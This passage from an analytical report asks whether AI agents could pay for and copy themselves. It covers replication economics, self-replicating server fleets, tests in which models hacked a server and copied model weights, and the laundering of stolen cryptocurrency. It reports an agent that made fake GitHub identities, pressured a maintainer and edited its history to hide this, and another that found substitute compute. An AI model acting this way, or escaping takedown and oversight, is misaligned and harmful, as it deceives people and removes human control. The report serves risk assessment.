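E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. C_inf is the cost of running the language model, C_tool covers other paid tools and services, C_cloud covers servers and storage, and C_tx covers cryptocurrency transfer fees. C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts. It could be large, because agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can ruin a long task. The formula leaves out laundering costs and losses from frozen coins, so a criminal's agent would need more revenue than the formula implies.

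Some people object that agents will not earn enough to meet this condition. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. The first point is convincing, but an agent that is profitable only some of the time also needs savings to cover its costs the rest of the time.

To reach level 3, an agent's copies have to appear faster than other people shut them down:

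λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose that, on average, each copy produces another every 60 days and lasts 90 days. The population then grows by 1/60 − 1/90, or about 0.56%, a day and doubles roughly every four months. If hosting companies cut the average life to 30 days, the population shrinks by about 1.7% a day and halves every six weeks.

This condition is a reasonable guide if the copies fail one at a time. But copies that rent from the same company or use the same model provider can all fail within hours. The average takedown rate is a poor measure of that risk.

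Qu and colleagues also consider who gets the money. Each copy could have its own wallet, all the copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, since developers need a reason to build them. But a shared wallet would fail the second of the six steps, because the developer could empty it and leave the copies unable to pay their rent.

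### A fleet that runs on fixed rules

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that rents its own servers and copies itself. It follows fixed rules and is not a language model. Each copy, or node, shares freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another. Dogariu and Pouwelse want files to stay available even if a company or government wants them removed. The project isn't criminal, but a criminal would value the same resistance to shutdown.

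A person has to start the first node by creating a wallet, renting a server and installing the software. From then on, each node has its own bitcoin wallet and goes through the following rules every 12 hours:

- If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends all its bitcoin to the richest node it can find and waits for its lease to end.
- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys enough credit to get back to 30.
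- If it can pay for a copy and still have a healthy reserve, it rents a second server, installs the software there and gives the new node a wallet with some money in it.
- Otherwise it does nothing until the next check.

The size of the reserve depends on a number, c, that Dogariu and Pouwelse call caution. After copying itself, a node must have enough money left for 60 × (1 + c) days. The first node has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep enough for 90 days. Each new node inherits its parent's caution with a small random change, within limits that keep the reserve between 81 and 114 days.

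The parent pays for the new node's first 30 days and gives it 40% of the remaining bitcoin. Ignoring fees, a parent that starts with enough money for R days has enough left for about 0.6R − 6 days. To keep a 90-day reserve after copying itself, it must start with enough for at least 160 days.

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested EternalSeedBox on a single workstation. The nodes ran the real software, with changes that sped up time so that a simulated day took about 22 seconds. The Bitcoin network was a private replica, and the server market was an imitation that accepted the replica's coins. The paper presents EternalSeedBox as the first self-replicating agent to acquire servers through a commercial market on real payment infrastructure. That claim fits the design better than the reported runs, which involved no real seller.

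### What €10,000 bought

In one run, the first node received €10,000 and no node earned anything. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 simulated days. The first node died on day 49 and the last on day 153.

A server cost €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 buys about 102 node-months, or 3,061 node-days. Divided among 33 nodes, that comes to about 93 days each, which roughly explains why the median node in the simulation lasted 90 days.

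A single node that never copied itself could have run for about eight and a half years on the same money. Copying protected the fleet against losing one server, but it spread the money over more servers without adding any, so the whole fleet had shut down within five months.

In the other run, the nodes received income, and the fleet stayed between roughly 40 and 80 nodes for 510 simulated days, until the workstation crashed and ended the run. There were 268 births and 190 deaths. More than half of the nodes lived for less than about 80 days, but the fleet survived because a few rich nodes kept producing new ones.

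None of the income came from users. Dogariu and Pouwelse set it at ten times the rent, partly because their replica of the Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. Even so, the nodes received several times their rent while the income was on. They switched the income off whenever the fleet reached 60 nodes and back on when it fell to 40, because their workstation could not handle many more than 60. The size of the fleet therefore reflects the limits of one computer more than the economics.

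Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge this but still conclude that such a fleet can sustain itself and grow when its income covers the rent. The runs do not fully support that conclusion. A node that earned exactly its rent would never save enough for a copy, and a bad month would eventually shut it down with nothing to replace it. To last, a fleet needs a surplus that pays for replacements, and neither run tested how large that surplus has to be.

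In the income run, excluding the first 200 days, less cautious nodes produced about 50% more copies than cautious ones while money was coming in. They also died slightly less often when it stopped, though the designers had expected the opposite. Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that the pauses were too short for savings to matter. If so, rapid copying works well when money is plentiful, but the run provides little evidence about a fleet that is struggling to earn.

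A real fleet would probably struggle to cover its costs. Each node has to earn €3.27 a day, but someone who has finished downloading a file has no reason to pay for it. Storage on EternalSeedBox costs €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial price. Its natural customers are people whose files nobody else will host, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave it to later work to find a way to charge them.

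### Who could still stop EternalSeedBox

Every node rents from the same marketplace, so the fleet would have no other source of servers if that company raised its prices, closed or refused to serve the nodes. No hosting company in the simulation tried to shut nodes down, so the runs tested the break-even condition to some extent but did not test the takedown condition.

The nodes also check a shared code repository every minute and install whatever they find there, without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who controlled the repository could reprogram or shut down every node with one change. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to have users vote on changes instead, which would still leave people in charge of the software.

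The way the nodes hold money is also a weakness. A parent creates its child's private key and keeps no copy, which is good practice. But a dying node that finds no other node sends its remaining coins to the operator's wallet, a fallback that the designers intend to remove. The key also sits on an ordinary rented server, where the hosting company could in principle read it, a risk that Spore.fun's sealed processors were meant to prevent.

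EternalSeedBox shows that software needs very little intelligence to buy servers and copy itself onto them. A short list of rules is enough once a programmer has connected it to a willing seller. The hard part is earning the money, which EternalSeedBox did not have to do because the experimenters supplied it.

### A purchase from real sellers

In February 2026, a language-model agent seems to have rented a server with real money and set up a second bot on it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for building personal AI assistants. Alby (2026), a company that makes bitcoin wallets, presented it as the first AI agent to create a "child" and pay for its own infrastructure over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments.

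The fullest account is *Cause for Concern* (2026), a news story that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. It reports that the agent found a hosting company that accepted Lightning payments, installed the second bot there and then bought it access to a language model. The company that sold the access confirmed that this was its first documented sale to an AI agent.

The story also includes the hard-to-believe claim that no human knew what was happening. Alby itself calls the case an experiment, and a man named Roland went on a bitcoin channel to explain it. Neither Alby nor Roland says that the agent had earned the money it spent. Alby also benefits from publicity about agents that use bitcoin wallets.

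Even so, this is in one respect better evidence than EternalSeedBox or Spore.fun, because the money was real and the sellers were apparently ordinary businesses. Phala, by contrast, had built Spore.fun and wanted to host its agents. The agent took the fourth step, but it is unclear how much a person prepared for it.

### RepliBench, a test of separate skills

The UK's AISI created RepliBench in 2025 to find out how close models were to spreading by themselves. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying the model onto a new computer, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing a financial service's identity check. Models attempt the tasks separately, in simplified settings, so a good score does not mean a model can do them all in sequence.

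Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of success on 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten tries at a task. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each try would pass that mark. An agent might well get ten tries at renting a server, but it may not get a second try after failing an identity check.

Scores rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 scored less than 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two models scored over 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access afterwards. AISI thought at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

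The report gives only overall results for these areas, so it doesn't show how difficult the identity check was. High scores for obtaining money and computing power suggest that an agent might get past such checks, but those scores come from simplified versions of the tasks.

EternalSeedBox has almost the opposite strengths. It can install itself on a new server and keep paying for it, because programmers wrote out those steps in advance, but it has no way to earn money. A language model could presumably use ordinary software like this for the steps it does poorly, so RepliBench's low scores for copying are less reassuring than they might seem.

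### Copying tests in 2026

Those scores are now out of date. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence at once. The researchers used their own deliberately vulnerable server and told the agents to break into it, copy a language model onto it and get the copy to answer questions.

Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents run on their companies' computers and could not access their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

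| Model | Took full control of the server | Transferred the model | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

In spring 2025, Claude already broke in on every attempt. Nearly all the improvement since then has been in copying, where AISI had found models weak. GPT-5.4 completed the whole sequence in 33% of runs, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one processor.

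The copies could also replicate themselves. Air and colleagues set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one of them. It copied itself to the next machine, and each copy did the same until the model reached the last machine, after 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

A successful copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long and a third of attempts succeed, each agent produces a new copy every 1.5 to 3 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, so in principle copies could appear far faster than defenders remove them.

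Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for the agents in practice is probably finding servers they can break into that also have a suitable AI processor, which few servers on the internet have. They did not test this, and instead gave the agents the address of a server that was easy to break into, had no defences and contained a powerful AI processor. An agent that pays for servers avoids this search, but its budget limits how many copies it can have.

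These agents copied themselves because researchers asked them to. By December 2025, AISI had not seen a model try this spontaneously in its tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they did not have the means to make one very hard to remove.

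METR depended on the companies' cooperation, and each company could redact its confidential information or silently leave the project before approving what METR published about it. But the conclusion seems sound, and METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits both parts of the assessment, since OpenAI's agents got started easily but still depended on OpenAI's computers.

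Some companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic used to require stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but it no longer lists that ability as a threshold. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that cannot delay a release.

### Avoiding an identity check or passing it

The simplest way for an agent to avoid an identity check is to buy from a seller that doesn't require one. EternalSeedBox's chosen marketplace advertises that customers don't even need an email address. Qu and colleagues also point to services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and to a growing number of cloud services that accept it for servers.

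This leaves the agent fewer sellers to choose from, so those sellers are a natural place to look for it. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server buying, and some proposals would put further duties on the sellers. It is unclear how much such a seller could offer. EternalSeedBox and the OpenClaw agent needed ordinary servers, and no agent in these cases found an unfamiliar seller and rented the kind of processor that runs a capable language model.

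There is some evidence on whether agents would try to deceive a seller who did ask. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project ran on Mythos 5 and created several fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used them to press a volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Other agents later found and used accounts that an agent had left behind. Nobody had told any of the agents to deceive people.

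The volunteer rejected the code. AISI had switched off some of the model's safeguards, and cannot be sure when the agent understood that the people were real. A GitHub account is much easier to get than an account at a bank or a large cloud company, which may ask for a passport. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent may invent identities to reach its goal, but only weak evidence that they would pass a proper check.

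An agent working for a criminal can use documents the criminal supplies, whether their own or stolen. A disobedient agent might hire someone instead. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents already pay people to do physical tasks. A human would then be involved, though perhaps without understanding what the job was for.

### Renting a model or running one

EternalSeedBox's rules run on almost any computer, but a language-model agent also needs a model. It can either pay a company for each request or run a downloaded model on rented processors.

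An agent that pays for each request can use the strongest models and pays nothing while idle. However, the model's provider can read the requests, and can refuse them or close the account, as Anthropic did to the extortionist of 2025. Buying through a middleman who takes cryptocurrency hides the customer better, but the model may still refuse, and the provider can cut off the middleman.

Losing one account may not stop an agent. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes a METR test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Claude searched the internet for a free AI model and used it instead. Wiblin argues that limited computing power gives agents an everyday reason to look for more, since they often have to finish a task before their credits run out. Cutting off an agent's access would work better if several providers acted together,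 or if the agent depended on a model that only one company sold.

Nobody can withdraw a model that the agent has already downloaded. Its refusals are also a weak barrier, because anyone with the weights can train them away. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time in Air and colleagues' first copying test, but the researchers could often get around refusals by rewording the request. The disadvantages are that a downloaded model is weaker and needs an expensive processor.

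### The monthly bill

Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100, an older AI processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour. The larger Qwen model in their paper needs two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. Among hosted models, Qu and colleagues' cheap example costs about $1 an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, works out at about $11 an hour based on AISI's December test of break-ins. At these rates, a month of continuous use, or about 730 hours, would cost roughly $730 to $8,000.

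| What the agent runs on | Cost per hour | Cost of running all month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap hosted model | about $1 | about $730 |
| Small downloaded model on one A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |
| Larger downloaded model on two H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |
| Leading hosted model doing difficult hacking | about $11 | about $8,000 |

An agent that uses a hosted model also needs an ordinary server for its tools and files, which adds €98 a month at EternalSeedBox's price. Even the cheapest language-model agent running around the clock therefore costs several times as much as one of EternalSeedBox's nodes. If a euro and a dollar were worth the same, the €10,000 that bought 102 node-months would run an agent on a single A100 for 7 to 14 months.

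Whether an agent could afford this depends on how it earns money. GPT-5's search for new flaws in smart contracts left about $109 per flaw after paying for the model, enough for roughly one month of an ordinary server. A $75,000 ransom would pay for an A100 for four to eight years. That much money could support dozens of copies for a while, but such ransoms come rarely if at all, and the agent would have to launder the proceeds first.

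An agent does not have to run its model all day, though. EternalSeedBox makes a decision only twice a day, and an agent that used a cheap hosted model for one hour a day would pay about $30 a month for it. A server would bring the total to about $150. The agent that made $200 in a week from blog posts would have earned enough to cover a month, if it could find the sellers and get the money to them.

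## How stolen cryptocurrency is laundered: the Bybit and Binance thefts

An agent that stole its income would have to launder it before many sellers would accept it. There is no confirmed case of an AI agent doing this, so the best evidence about laundering comes from human thieves. The two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record hit the exchanges Bybit, in February 2025, and Binance, in October 2026, and the FBI attributes both to North Korea. Software did most of the work of moving the money stolen from Binance. Turning stolen coins into ordinary money still depends on people, but an agent might not need ordinary money.

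### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit kept a large store of ether, Ethereum's own coin, in a wallet that required several people to sign each payment. The signers approved payments through Safe Wallet, software from an outside company. Two days before the theft, the hackers tampered with Safe Wallet's web pages, according to *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on an AI tool for labelling laundering transactions. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but their approval gave the hackers control of the wallet.

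The thieves took 401,000 ether, worth $1.068 billion, and about 113,000 related tokens worth another $329 million, according to *RiskTagger*. Other estimates of the total run from $1.46 billion to $1.5 billion, probably because they use different prices.

Five days after the theft, the FBI reported in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) that the thieves had already converted some of the stolen cryptocurrency to bitcoin and other coins and spread it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor and expected the group to launder the coins further before exchanging them for ordinary money.

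According to *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026), the thieves first split the coins among many intermediate accounts and also swapped tokens through smart contracts. They then moved much of the money to other blockchains, mainly Bitcoin, and put some through mixers such as Tornado Cash. *LOCARD* (2026), a paper on a tracing tool, found a surge in swaps from ether to bitcoin between 1 and 3 March. It also found groups of addresses funded by the same few earlier addresses, so the number of addresses is weak evidence of how many people were involved.

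The thieves laundered 499,000 ether in ten days, according to VOA's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*, which uses figures from Elliptic, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. Cashing out through brokers then took several months. Companies froze only about 3% of the money, or roughly $44 million. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, so investigators could watch much of the money move but not stop it.

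### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that most of the money left in about 20 minutes, although VOA reports that the withdrawals from all 11 affected blockchains took about four hours.

The FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the Binance theft to North Korea's TraderTraitor within days (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Two tracing companies, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had named North Korea within a day (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026). North Korea denies involvement. It was an obvious suspect because it is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size, according to White's *It's always North Korea* (2026).

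People had spent months preparing for those 20 minutes. Binance traced the break-in to a single job interview, and the attackers then moved through its systems using fake recruitment interviews and compromised software, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) adds that they tampered with a developer tool and hijacked some of Binance's internal AI tools. This gave them access to the systems that sign payments from Binance's wallets.

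The AI tooling in that account belonged to the victim, so the case partly resembles the theft from AIXBT, in which an attacker got into the dashboard of somebody else's agent. This case is evidence that giving AI tools access to important systems is risky, but not that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

Experts disagree about how much the attackers used AI. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, inferred from the group's new techniques that it was making ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. But he also said "their bread and butter is the human part", meaning identifying employees with access and winning their trust. In Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*, the economist Eswar Prasad said AI was "turbocharging" hackers' ability to find subtle flaws. Elliptic, by contrast, found no sign of an AI agent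 in the laundering.

These views do not necessarily conflict, because Carlsen and Prasad were mainly discussing how hackers find and attack their targets, while Elliptic was discussing what happened to the money. A group could use AI heavily in its attacks and ordinary software to launder the proceeds. Carlsen's inference is also indirect, since good hackers may have developed a new technique without AI.

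### Where the Binance money went

About 54% of the stolen money, or roughly $3.5 billion, was in stablecoins, which the thieves had to swap before the issuers froze them. They swapped about $786 million worth in time, according to VOA, which is less than a quarter. Tether, Circle and others froze or seized $2.85 billion in all, or 44% of the $6.43 billion that Elliptic estimates was stolen.

The thieves spread the rest quickly. By 2 November, they had used about 12,000 wallets and made 40,000 transactions, Greig reported. By 6 November, the totals had risen to more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains and 65,000 transactions, according to The Block. They had also swapped about $124 million of lesser-known coins into bitcoin, on top of the $1.48 billion in bitcoin they had stolen directly.

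Some of the later steps were meant to slow investigators down. VOA's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds* describes how the launderers created at least six tokens and traded them between their own wallets to make transfers look like trading profits. Only about $430,000 passed through these tokens, and all of the trades remain on the public record.

By 9 November, about $10 million of the stolen money had gone through CoinJoin, which combines several users' bitcoin payments in one transaction, and about $16 million had gone to two other mixing services. By around 20 November, the CoinJoin total had reached at least $247 million, according to UA.News. That was still a small part of the theft. Global Ledger (2026), another company that sells tracing services, estimates that bridges carried $2.01 billion of stolen money in 2025, more than three times as much as mixers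 and similar services.

The thieves' nine largest Ethereum wallets and the stolen bitcoin were still untouched on 9 November, and about $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the theft on 20 November. Elliptic thought the thieves had turned only a negligible amount into cash. It expects them to swap the remaining ether in small batches and then use brokers and Chinese laundering networks, as they did after the Bybit theft.

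### Scripts or an AI agent

Elliptic told The Block that the laundering was "clearly automated, but nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions". Some people had suspected an agent because the transfers were so fast. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, thought people were supervising ordinary software. Chainalysis similarly described procedures prepared in advance, in which money arriving in a wallet started the next stage.

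The best evidence that the launderers used scripts rather than an AI agent is how the software handled failure. It often resent failed transactions unchanged, whereas a capable agent would probably have looked for the reason and tried something else, according to CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*. The software also reused the same amounts. But the launderers started using six different bridges within 100 minutes on 30 October, and Elliptic could not tell whether people or another automated system chose them.

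This is fairly good evidence against an agent that directed each transfer, but it does not rule out a person who asked a language model to write the scripts, or an agent that wrote a script and left it running. Both would leave much the same trail. An agent would have good reason to use a script for repetitive transfers, because a script costs almost nothing to run and does not make arithmetic mistakes.

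The case therefore suggests that an agent would not need much intelligence to move coins. As with EternalSeedBox's server rentals, a programmer can script most of the steps in advance. A language model would be more useful when something unexpected happened, such as a service closing or a company blocking a transfer.

### Can agents launder money in seconds?

TRM Labs makes the strongest claim about speed in *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, writing that when software can transact independently, moving money through many transfers and across blockchains "can occur in seconds". The article cites no case of an agent doing this. Its main example is a compromised or badly configured agent that "could" scatter money before a person noticed. It mentions the Bybit theft to show that speed matters, but does not claim that an agent laundered the money.

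The article also describes the change as a move from manual work to "preprogrammed logic", and says that simple scripts can speed up laundering without advanced machine learning. This undermines the idea that AI agents account for the change. TRM Labs also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that crime involving AI requires defences that use AI, because it sells tracing tools.

TRM Labs' *Artificial intelligence* scores criminals' use of AI at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. The score covers laundering along with targeting, deception and cashing out, so it cannot show how often criminals use AI to launder money.

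The claim is true of a single transfer or a short series of them, but the two thefts show that we can infer little from this about a whole laundering operation. The Binance launderers averaged about one transaction every 11 seconds in the first eight days after the theft, yet after three weeks they had still not cashed out much. The Bybit thieves took ten days to make the swaps and months to deal with the brokers.

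Large sums are slow to launder partly because selling a lot at once pushes the price down, and faster software cannot do much about that. An agent with a few thousand dollars would not have this problem, so it might finish its swaps in minutes.

Speed did matter a great deal at one stage, when the thieves had to convert stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them. The Binance thieves were too slow to convert most of the money, and a faster system might have let them keep more of it. But issuers can also automate freezes, and a thief who stole only ether or bitcoin would not have to hurry for this reason, because no issuer can freeze those.

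### What still depends on people

The table shows who or what carries out each stage now and whether an agent could take over. The last column is a judgement based on these cases, because nobody has published a test of an agent laundering money from beginning to end.

| Stage | Who or what does it now | Could an agent take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting coins among wallets | Scripts | Yes, but it would add little |
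| Swapping coins and crossing blockchains | Scripts, with people probably choosing the services | Plausibly, including the choice of services |
| Mixing | Mixing services, some of which people coordinate | It could use a service, but would depend on one being available |
| Deciding when to wait | Probably people | Plausibly |
| Dealing with brokers | People with established contacts | Only with difficulty |
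| Opening bank accounts and passing identity checks | People, sometimes under false names | Probably only with a person's help |

Brokers are hard to replace because the arrangement depends on trust. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the coins will be frozen. If Barnhart is right, anyone tracing the Binance money may already be following the launderers rather than the thieves.

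Elliptic is less sure that the handover has happened. It thinks North Korea probably still controls most of the coins, although some of those already moving may have reached Chinese networks. Robinson noticed that a growing share of the mixing took place during certain hours of the day, which might mean that people working in China had taken over. In both accounts, people run the later stages.

North Korea has spent nearly a decade building relationships with these brokers and can offer them billions of dollars' worth of business. An unknown agent with a few thousand dollars would have no reputation and could offer little profit. A broker could keep its coins with little to fear, since the agent could not complain to the police or threaten anyone in person. Holding the broker's fee in a smart contract would help only if an oracle could confirm the bank transfer.

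The hacking takes few people. TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members, according to The Straits Times, while Carlsen estimates that about 20 people do the core work. Neither figure includes the launderers in China. Replacing the hackers with AI agents would therefore save this group little labour, and its relationships would be the hardest part to replace.

North Korea's thieves are also an unusual model for an AI agent. Carlsen said that they care little about hiding who they are, because they do not expect anyone to arrest them, and concentrate on selling the coins quickly. An agent can't be arrested either, but it can be switched off, so one hiding from its operator would need to keep its identity secret as well as move its money. The two thefts provide almost no evidence about how an agent could keep its identity secret.

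### Spending coins without cashing them out

North Korea needs ordinary money, or goods bought with it. An agent that wants only computing power may be able to skip the off-ramp by paying a server company and a model provider in cryptocurrency. This would remove the two stages in the table that depend most on people.

The sums an agent would need to launder are also far smaller and easier to handle. Its monthly bill would be between $150 and $8,000. Even at $8,000 a month, laundering the amount stolen from Binance would take thousands of years.

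But the server company will still have to take the agent's coins to an exchange sooner or later, because it pays for electricity, staff and machines mostly in ordinary money. If the exchange links the coins to a theft, it may freeze the company's account or ask where the money came from. A careful seller therefore has a reason to refuse suspicious coins, even if it never asks for a customer's name, so the agent would depend on finding sellers careless enough to accept them.

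Crypto payment cards let people pay sellers that do not accept cryptocurrency. The customer loads the card with cryptocurrency, and the card company converts it and pays the shop in ordinary money through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. To the shop, it looks like any other card payment. The card company is an off-ramp, and the banks behind it normally have to identify the cardholder, but some issuers and resellers ask for very little identification, particularly for prepaid cards with low limits.

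Such cards would be almost useless for laundering billions, but a low limit might cover an agent's monthly server bill. An agent could also use a virtual card, which is just a number and so needs no postal address. Weak identity checks on cards therefore matter more for self-funding agents than for large thefts. The card company can still block the card, and a cloud company may also ask for identification or reject prepaid cards. There is no public evidence that an agent has used such a card to spend stolen money.

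### What fees and freezes cost

Launderers charge for their work, and a freeze can take a large part of what is left. The money a thief can use is roughly:

usable income = S × (1 − f) × (1 − r)ⁿ

S is the amount stolen, f the share that companies freeze, r the fee at each stage and n the number of stages that charge a fee. Chinese subcontractors usually take 3% to 5% per stage, Carlsen said, according to HeadTopics' *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태*. He added that North Korea would still make an enormous profit even if fees took 30% of the stolen money.

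The table applies this to a theft of $100,000, using the frozen shares from the two cases. The number of stages is an assumption.

| Share frozen | Left after the freeze | Left after three fees of 5% | Left if fees take 30% in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as with Bybit | $97,000 | $83,200 | $67,900 |
| 44%, as with Binance | $56,000 | $48,000 | $39,200 |

In the Binance case with three fees, the thief keeps less than half of the stolen funds. An agent with such losses would have to steal about twice as much to break even as it would without them.

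Whether this loss matters depends on the agent's profit margin. A $75,000 ransom would shrink to $36,000, so an extortionist paying $168 per attempt would have to succeed about once in 210 attempts to break even, instead of once in 450, which is still a low rate. But GPT-5's search for new flaws in smart contracts made a profit of only 5.9% of its takings, so two 3% fees would wipe it out.

An agent that avoided brokers would pay only the fees for swaps, bridges and mixing, which may well be less than the cost of using brokers. It might also lose less to freezes, because a $2,000 theft is unlikely to bring in the FBI and a group of cooperating companies. But if the agent holds all its money in one stablecoin, the issuer can freeze its whole balance at once, leaving it unable to pay that month's rent however low its average losses are over many thefts.

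Waiting costs an agent money too. North Korea can leave billions of dollars untouched for months while investigators lose interest. An agent running continuously on the cheapest hosted model would spend about $2,200 over three months of waiting, more than the average flaw GPT-5 found was worth. It would have to start with savings, cut its activity sharply, or spend the coins while people were still looking for them.

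## How investigators trace laundered cryptocurrency, and whether they could spot an AI agent

The blockchain permanently records where stolen coins are, so a thief who leaves them untouched for months is counting on investigators to lose interest. Investigators are good at following coins forward from a known theft. Software that tries to pick launderers out of millions of unknown wallets does much worse, and several studies from 2026 found that its best published scores were too high. Spotting an AI agent is harder still, because the obvious signs only indicate automation, which is common and legal.

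### From an address to an owner

One person can create any number of addresses, so an investigator first tries to work out which addresses have the same owner. A single Bitcoin payment can draw on coins at several addresses. The payer has to sign for each one, so they probably hold all the keys. The payment may also return change to a new address, which the investigator can add to the group if they recognise it as change. Investigators call such a group a cluster, which *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a set of addresses "thought to be controlled by a single person or organization".

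This reasoning fails for CoinJoin payments, which several users sign together. It also helps little on Ethereum, where a payment normally comes from one address. Investigators there need other clues, such as two addresses that got their first coins from the same source.

Next, the investigator needs a name for the cluster, and identifying the owner of one address in it is enough. Some addresses appear in ransom notes, court papers and sanctions lists, and an investigator can find others by making a small deposit at an exchange and watching where it goes. Tracing companies keep most of their labels private, but *Bitcoin Research with a Transaction Graph Dataset* (2024) includes nearly 100,000 Bitcoin addresses with the owner's name and type. That is a tiny share of all Bitcoin addresses. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) uses a copy of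 the ledger that ends in February 2020 and already contains about 610 million.

The investigator can then follow the money from cluster to cluster. A swap through a smart contract usually leaves a public record of which tokens went in and which came out. A bridge splits the trail between two blockchains, so the investigator has to match a deposit on one with a payout on the other, using the amount, the time and any reference that the bridge publishes. An exchange records its swaps in its own private books, so the trail stops there until the exchange reveals which customer received the deposit. The exchange's identity checks can then help identify that customer.

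### How much of a payment is stolen

Stolen coins soon end up in the same balance as clean ones, so the investigator also needs a rule for taint, the share of a balance or payment that counts as stolen. Suppose a wallet receives 10 stolen coins and then 90 clean ones, and spends 20. Three common rules give very different answers for how many of those 20 coins count as stolen.

| Rule | Coins counted as stolen in the payment of 20 | Taint of the payment | Coins counted as stolen in the remaining 80 |
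|---|---|---|---|
| Poison: any stolen money taints the whole balance | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Haircut: every payment has the same taint as the balance | 2 | 10% | 8 |
| First in, first out: the oldest coins leave first | 10 | 50% | 0 |

The poison rule counts all 100 coins as stolen when only 10 were. If investigators applied it for long enough, much of the money in the economy would count as stolen, including the takings of innocent shopkeepers. The haircut rule keeps the stolen total at 10 but spreads it more thinly over more wallets with each payment. First in, first out also keeps the total at 10 and leaves it in fewer wallets, but the result depends on the order in which the coins arrived. If the 90 clean coins had arrived first, the payment of 20 would count as entirely clean.

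The coins in a balance are interchangeable, so none of these rules is the correct one. But a server company that refused payments with more than 25% taint would accept these 20 coins under the haircut rule and reject them under the other two. An agent that paid with them might keep or lose its server depending on which tracing software the company had bought.

All three rules also depend on somebody having already reported the theft. To find unreported crimes, researchers have tried to train computers to recognize laundering.

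### The 2019 dataset and the closed dark market

Much of the public research uses data from the tracing company Elliptic. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) released data on 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 links showing how money flowed between them. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 of the transactions illicit, because the sender was, for example, a scam or a ransomware group, and 42,019 licit. The rest had no label. The transactions come from 49 snapshots taken about two weeks apart, from January 2016 to October 2017.

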